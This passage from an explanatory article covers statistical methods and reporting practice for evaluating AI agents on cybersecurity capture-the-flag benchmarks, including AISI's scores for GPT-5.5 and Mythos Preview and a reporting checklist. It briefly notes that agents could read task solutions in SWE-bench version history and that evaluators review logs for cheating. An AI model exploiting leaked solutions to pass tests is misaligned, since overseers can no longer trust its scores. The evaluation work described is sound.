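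Agents A and B from the first section are the two extremes. Agent A always solves half of the challenges and never solves the rest, so W is zero. Agent B solves every challenge half of the time, so V is zero. Suppose an agent C solves half of the challenges 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. All three have a true pass@1 of 50%, and on 40 challenges their standard errors in percentage points are:

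| Runs per challenge | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 7.9 | 0 | 4.7 |

For agent C, increasing the runs per challenge from one to five reduces the error considerably, but going from five to ten barely reduces it further. Doubling the number of challenges to 80, with five runs each, would bring the error down to 3.9 points, which is lower than any number of runs on the original 40 could achieve.

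V matters only if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the challenges tested. An evaluator who only wants to know how well a model does on these particular 40 challenges can ignore V and get a precise answer with enough runs. CTF scores usually serve as evidence about hacking ability in general, so the interval should account for V.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a more elaborate method in its report AI 800-3. The method uses generalized linear mixed models to estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. According to NIST, it can estimate accuracy beyond the benchmark's own questions, show how much of the variance comes from each source, and often measure uncertainty more precisely. NIST tested it on 22 language models using three question-answering benchmarks, but did not test it on agents.

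Evaluators can also save money by repeating some challenges fewer times than others. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a tool that stops repeating a task when the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%. A CTF evaluation with five runs per challenge has far fewer runs to cut. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single success on a dangerous task may be the most important result.

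### Comparing two models on the same challenges

When two models attempt the same challenges, a paired comparison subtracts one model's result from the other's on each challenge and calculates the error from those differences. Calculating the error in each score separately loses useful information. If a benchmark has many hard challenges, both scores will be low, but the difference between them may hardly change.

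With one run per challenge, each difference is 1, 0 or −1. Their average is the gap between the scores, and their spread gives the standard error of the gap. For 7 solves against 5 on 40 challenges, the result depends on how much the two sets of solves overlap:

| Solved by both | Only by the first model | Only by the second model | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 3.4 points |
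| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4.9 points |
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 8.6 points |

Pairing can cut the error to less than half of the 8.0 points calculated earlier if the models tend to solve the same challenges. Even so, a lead of 7 to 5 is never convincing. In the first row, the models disagree on only two challenges. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and two tosses land the same way half the time. If one model won every disagreement, there would have to be at least six for the probability of such a one-sided result to fall below 5%.

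When each model attempts a challenge several times, the evaluator subtracts one model's success rate on that challenge from the other's. Readers can do the same calculation only if the evaluator publishes results for each challenge, not just each model's average.

### Resampling by challenge

Some measures, such as pass@k and time horizons, have no simple formula for the standard error. Evaluators often estimate it with the bootstrap, which simulates repeating the experiment by resampling the existing data.

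In its May 2026 report on time horizons, AISI used 1,000 "hierarchical resamples of tasks/runs". An evaluator with 71 challenges and five runs of each would draw 71 challenges at random, allowing repeats, then draw five runs from each chosen challenge, again allowing repeats, and calculate the score. After the evaluator has done this 1,000 times, the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% interval. To compare two models, the evaluator uses the same drawn challenges for both and records the difference in their scores each time.

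A common mistake is to pool the runs and treat them as 355 independent results. For a model like agent A, this would give a standard error of 2.7 points instead of the correct 5.9, because five identical results on one challenge carry no more information than one.

Resampling can't make up for challenges that the benchmark lacks. Every resample of AISI's suite draws its longest tasks from the same six.

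### AISI's expert-level scores for GPT-5.5

In spring 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on its expert-level challenges. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives average success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the model's system card, includes AISI's results from before the release, with intervals:

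| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |

The card doesn't define the ±, but its meaning can be inferred from the pass@5 figures, which equal 19 and 15 out of 21. The 95% intervals calculated over 21 challenges exactly match the card's ±12.9 and ±19.8, so the ± is almost certainly a 95% interval and the expert set almost certainly had 21 challenges. If so, the standard error of GPT-5.5's pass@1 is about 8 points, and a reader who mistook ±15.9 for one standard error would think the score half as precise as it is.

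The interval also seems to cover both the choice of challenges and the randomness of runs. If AISI had treated the 105 runs (five on each of 21 challenges) as independent, the interval would have been only ±9.0. Splitting the variance with the formula above gives these approximate standard errors for GPT-5.5:

| Runs on each of the 21 challenges | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 points |
| 5 | 8.1 points |
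| Unlimited | 7.4 points |

Five runs per challenge had already removed most of the error that repeated runs can remove. Halving the remaining error would take about 84 challenges instead of 21, and expert-level challenges are hard to produce.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 runs (71.4%) and Mythos Preview in 72 of 105 (68.6%), a difference of three runs. GPT-5.5's score in OpenAI's card was five successes lower. In April, AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview, without an interval in the text. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, which may explain part of the change in its score. Either model can come out ahead depending on which published figures are compared, but none of these gaps is larger than one standard error.

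GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 is larger but still uncertain. At pass@5, GPT-5.5 solved four more challenges. Even if it also solved every challenge that GPT-5.4 did, the lead could be due to chance, because when two equally good models differ on four challenges, one of them solves all four 12.5% of the time. A paired comparison of the pass@1 scores, which differ by 14.3 points, might give a clearer answer, but it would require the results for each challenge.

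Cyber ranges have the opposite problem, with several runs but very few tasks. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed one range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs, and the later version completed it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, nine completions in 20 runs would split at least that unevenly between them about 37% of the time. The later version also completed a second range that the first could not, which is better evidence that it had improved. More runs on one network can't show how either version would do on a different one.

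### Error bars with different meanings

A ± or an error bar is useful only if the evaluator defines it. AISI's time-horizon chart has an inner band for the central 50% of resamples and an outer band for the central 95%, while its chart for The Last Ones shades the range between the worst and best runs. CAISI (2026) uses 95% confidence intervals for ExploitBench scores in its joint assessment with UK AISI of the model Kimi K3.

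A range based on few runs can be misleadingly narrow. A 2025 table on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard website, for the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 17.5% with a range of −0.00 to +0.00. The agent had solved 7 of the 40 challenges on both of its passes through the benchmark. The range reflects only the difference between those two passes, and the choice of challenges still leaves a standard error of up to 6 points. Most other models in the table had only one pass, so they have no range.

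### Who recommends what

Formal guidance on AI evaluation is recent, and much of it excludes agents. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI institutes, excludes agentic evaluations, although it says many of its practices also apply to them. It refers readers to other documents for agent reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises guidance that also excludes agents. It advises evaluators to keep versions of their evaluation code, record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, and review detailed results for errors.

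NAAIMES refers to NIST AI 800-2, among other documents. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on the first public draft by 31 March 2026 and noted that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with research findings on agent reliability.

Groups that run CTFs give the most specific advice on them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a function of compute, stating every protocol choice, and comparing generations of models under the same protocol at matched budgets. In joint work with Irregular, AISI called for evaluators to disclose limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a tight limit. AISI later said that it reports reliability and reach at different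 budgets, as well as the average score.

CAISI focuses on whether the solves are genuine. It recommends reviewing logs with AI tools and human checks, stating the task's rules in the prompt, and enforcing them. It also wants benchmark developers to specify what the agent may use. CAISI learned only from logs posted by other evaluators that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, with internet access while they ran it without.

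Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built shared software for running many agents on many benchmarks. It separates the scaffold from the benchmark, counts tokens and costs in the same way for every model, and logs each call. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000, and released the logs. None of the nine is a cybersecurity benchmark, because integrating one proved too difficult, but the problems they met would affect CTFs too:

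- **Few earlier results were comparable.** Only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of their models with the same scaffold.
- **The same model name didn't guarantee the same model.** Some providers replaced a model's weights without notice, and services that resell access could supply differently compressed versions under one name.
- **Scaffolds could fail silently.** A change to OpenAI's interface broke several agents, and failures of this kind can lower a score without anyone noticing.
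- **Log review caught an invalid result.** One customer-service scaffold had leaked benchmark data to the agent. They discovered this after paying for the runs and excluded them.

### A reporting checklist

The table combines these recommendations to evaluators with practices the sources follow in their own work. The practices are the entries on reach and reliability, cost, and early stopping.

| Item | What to report | Source |
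|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact model and settings | Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| Prompts and scoring | Prompts, scoring method and version of the code | Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| Protocol | Submissions, feedback, handling of long conversations, and one long run or several short ones | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Limits | Tokens, turns, cost and time | AISI and Irregular |
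| Budget curve | Scores at a range of budgets | AISI |
| Reach and reliability | How hard the solved tasks are and how consistently the model solves them, at each budget | AISI |
| Comparisons | The same protocol, matched budgets and a wide shared range | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Cost | Money and tokens spent, alongside accuracy | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Uncertainty | Estimates from an explicit statistical model | NIST |
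| Early stopping | The stopping rule and each decision | UK AISI |
| Rules and access | What the agent may do, including internet access | CAISI |
| Log review | How the evaluator looked for cheating and faults, and what turned up | CAISI and UK AISI |
| Evidence | Logs, or the configuration and review method if the logs must stay private | CAISI |

To interpret an interval, readers also need the number of challenges, the number of runs per challenge, and the confidence level. OpenAI's card omits all three for AISI's expert-level scores, so working out what the ± meant required a calculation that would have failed if the numbers had been rounded a little more.

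### Where the recommendations conflict

Publishing full logs can ruin a private set of challenges. The log of a successful run contains the flag and usually a working solution, which may end up in later models' training data. But published logs also let outsiders find errors. When people discovered that agents could read solutions in the version history of some SWE-bench tasks, they could check the posted logs to see how much this had affected the leaderboard.

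CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative subset of challenges and keeping the rest as a held-out test set. Evaluators who can't release any logs can still publish their configuration and review method. Secrecy is a poor reason to omit the token limit or the number of runs, since neither reveals anything about a challenge. Results for each challenge needn't reveal much either, and they allow a paired comparison. OpenAI already lists them for its private Cyber Range scenarios.

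Using the same settings for every model is similarly in tension with getting the best out of each one. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and treat their results as a lower bound. They point out that comparable settings don't guarantee full elicitation, since a model may do poorly only because the shared setup doesn't suit it. Tuning the setup for each model reduces this problem but makes the scores depend on how much tuning each model received.

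Even identical settings can be hard to define. McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high reasoning effort, which meant "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. Running every model at its maximum isn't a safe alternative, because Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. A shared setup is better for ranking models, while a setup tuned to each model is better for judging whether a model could be dangerous. Publishing both results shows readers how much of a model's score came from the tuning.

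Budget curves also use money that could go towards a more precise score. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost $40,000, or about $1.84 each on average. The same number of runs would cost $217,300 at $10 each, the average cost of AISI's 50-million-token runs. An evaluator with a fixed sum has to choose between longer runs, which can show that a model is capable of more, and more runs or more challenges, which can reduce the error in the score.

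According to METR (2026), a single score at a reasonable budget is enough if a model's score barely changes with spending, but the metric has to take spending into account if the score keeps rising. An evaluator could check which case applies by testing a small sample of challenges at a high limit. The sample would have to include hard challenges. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose above 10 million tokens, and a sample of ten tasks would miss all of these about 43% of the time.
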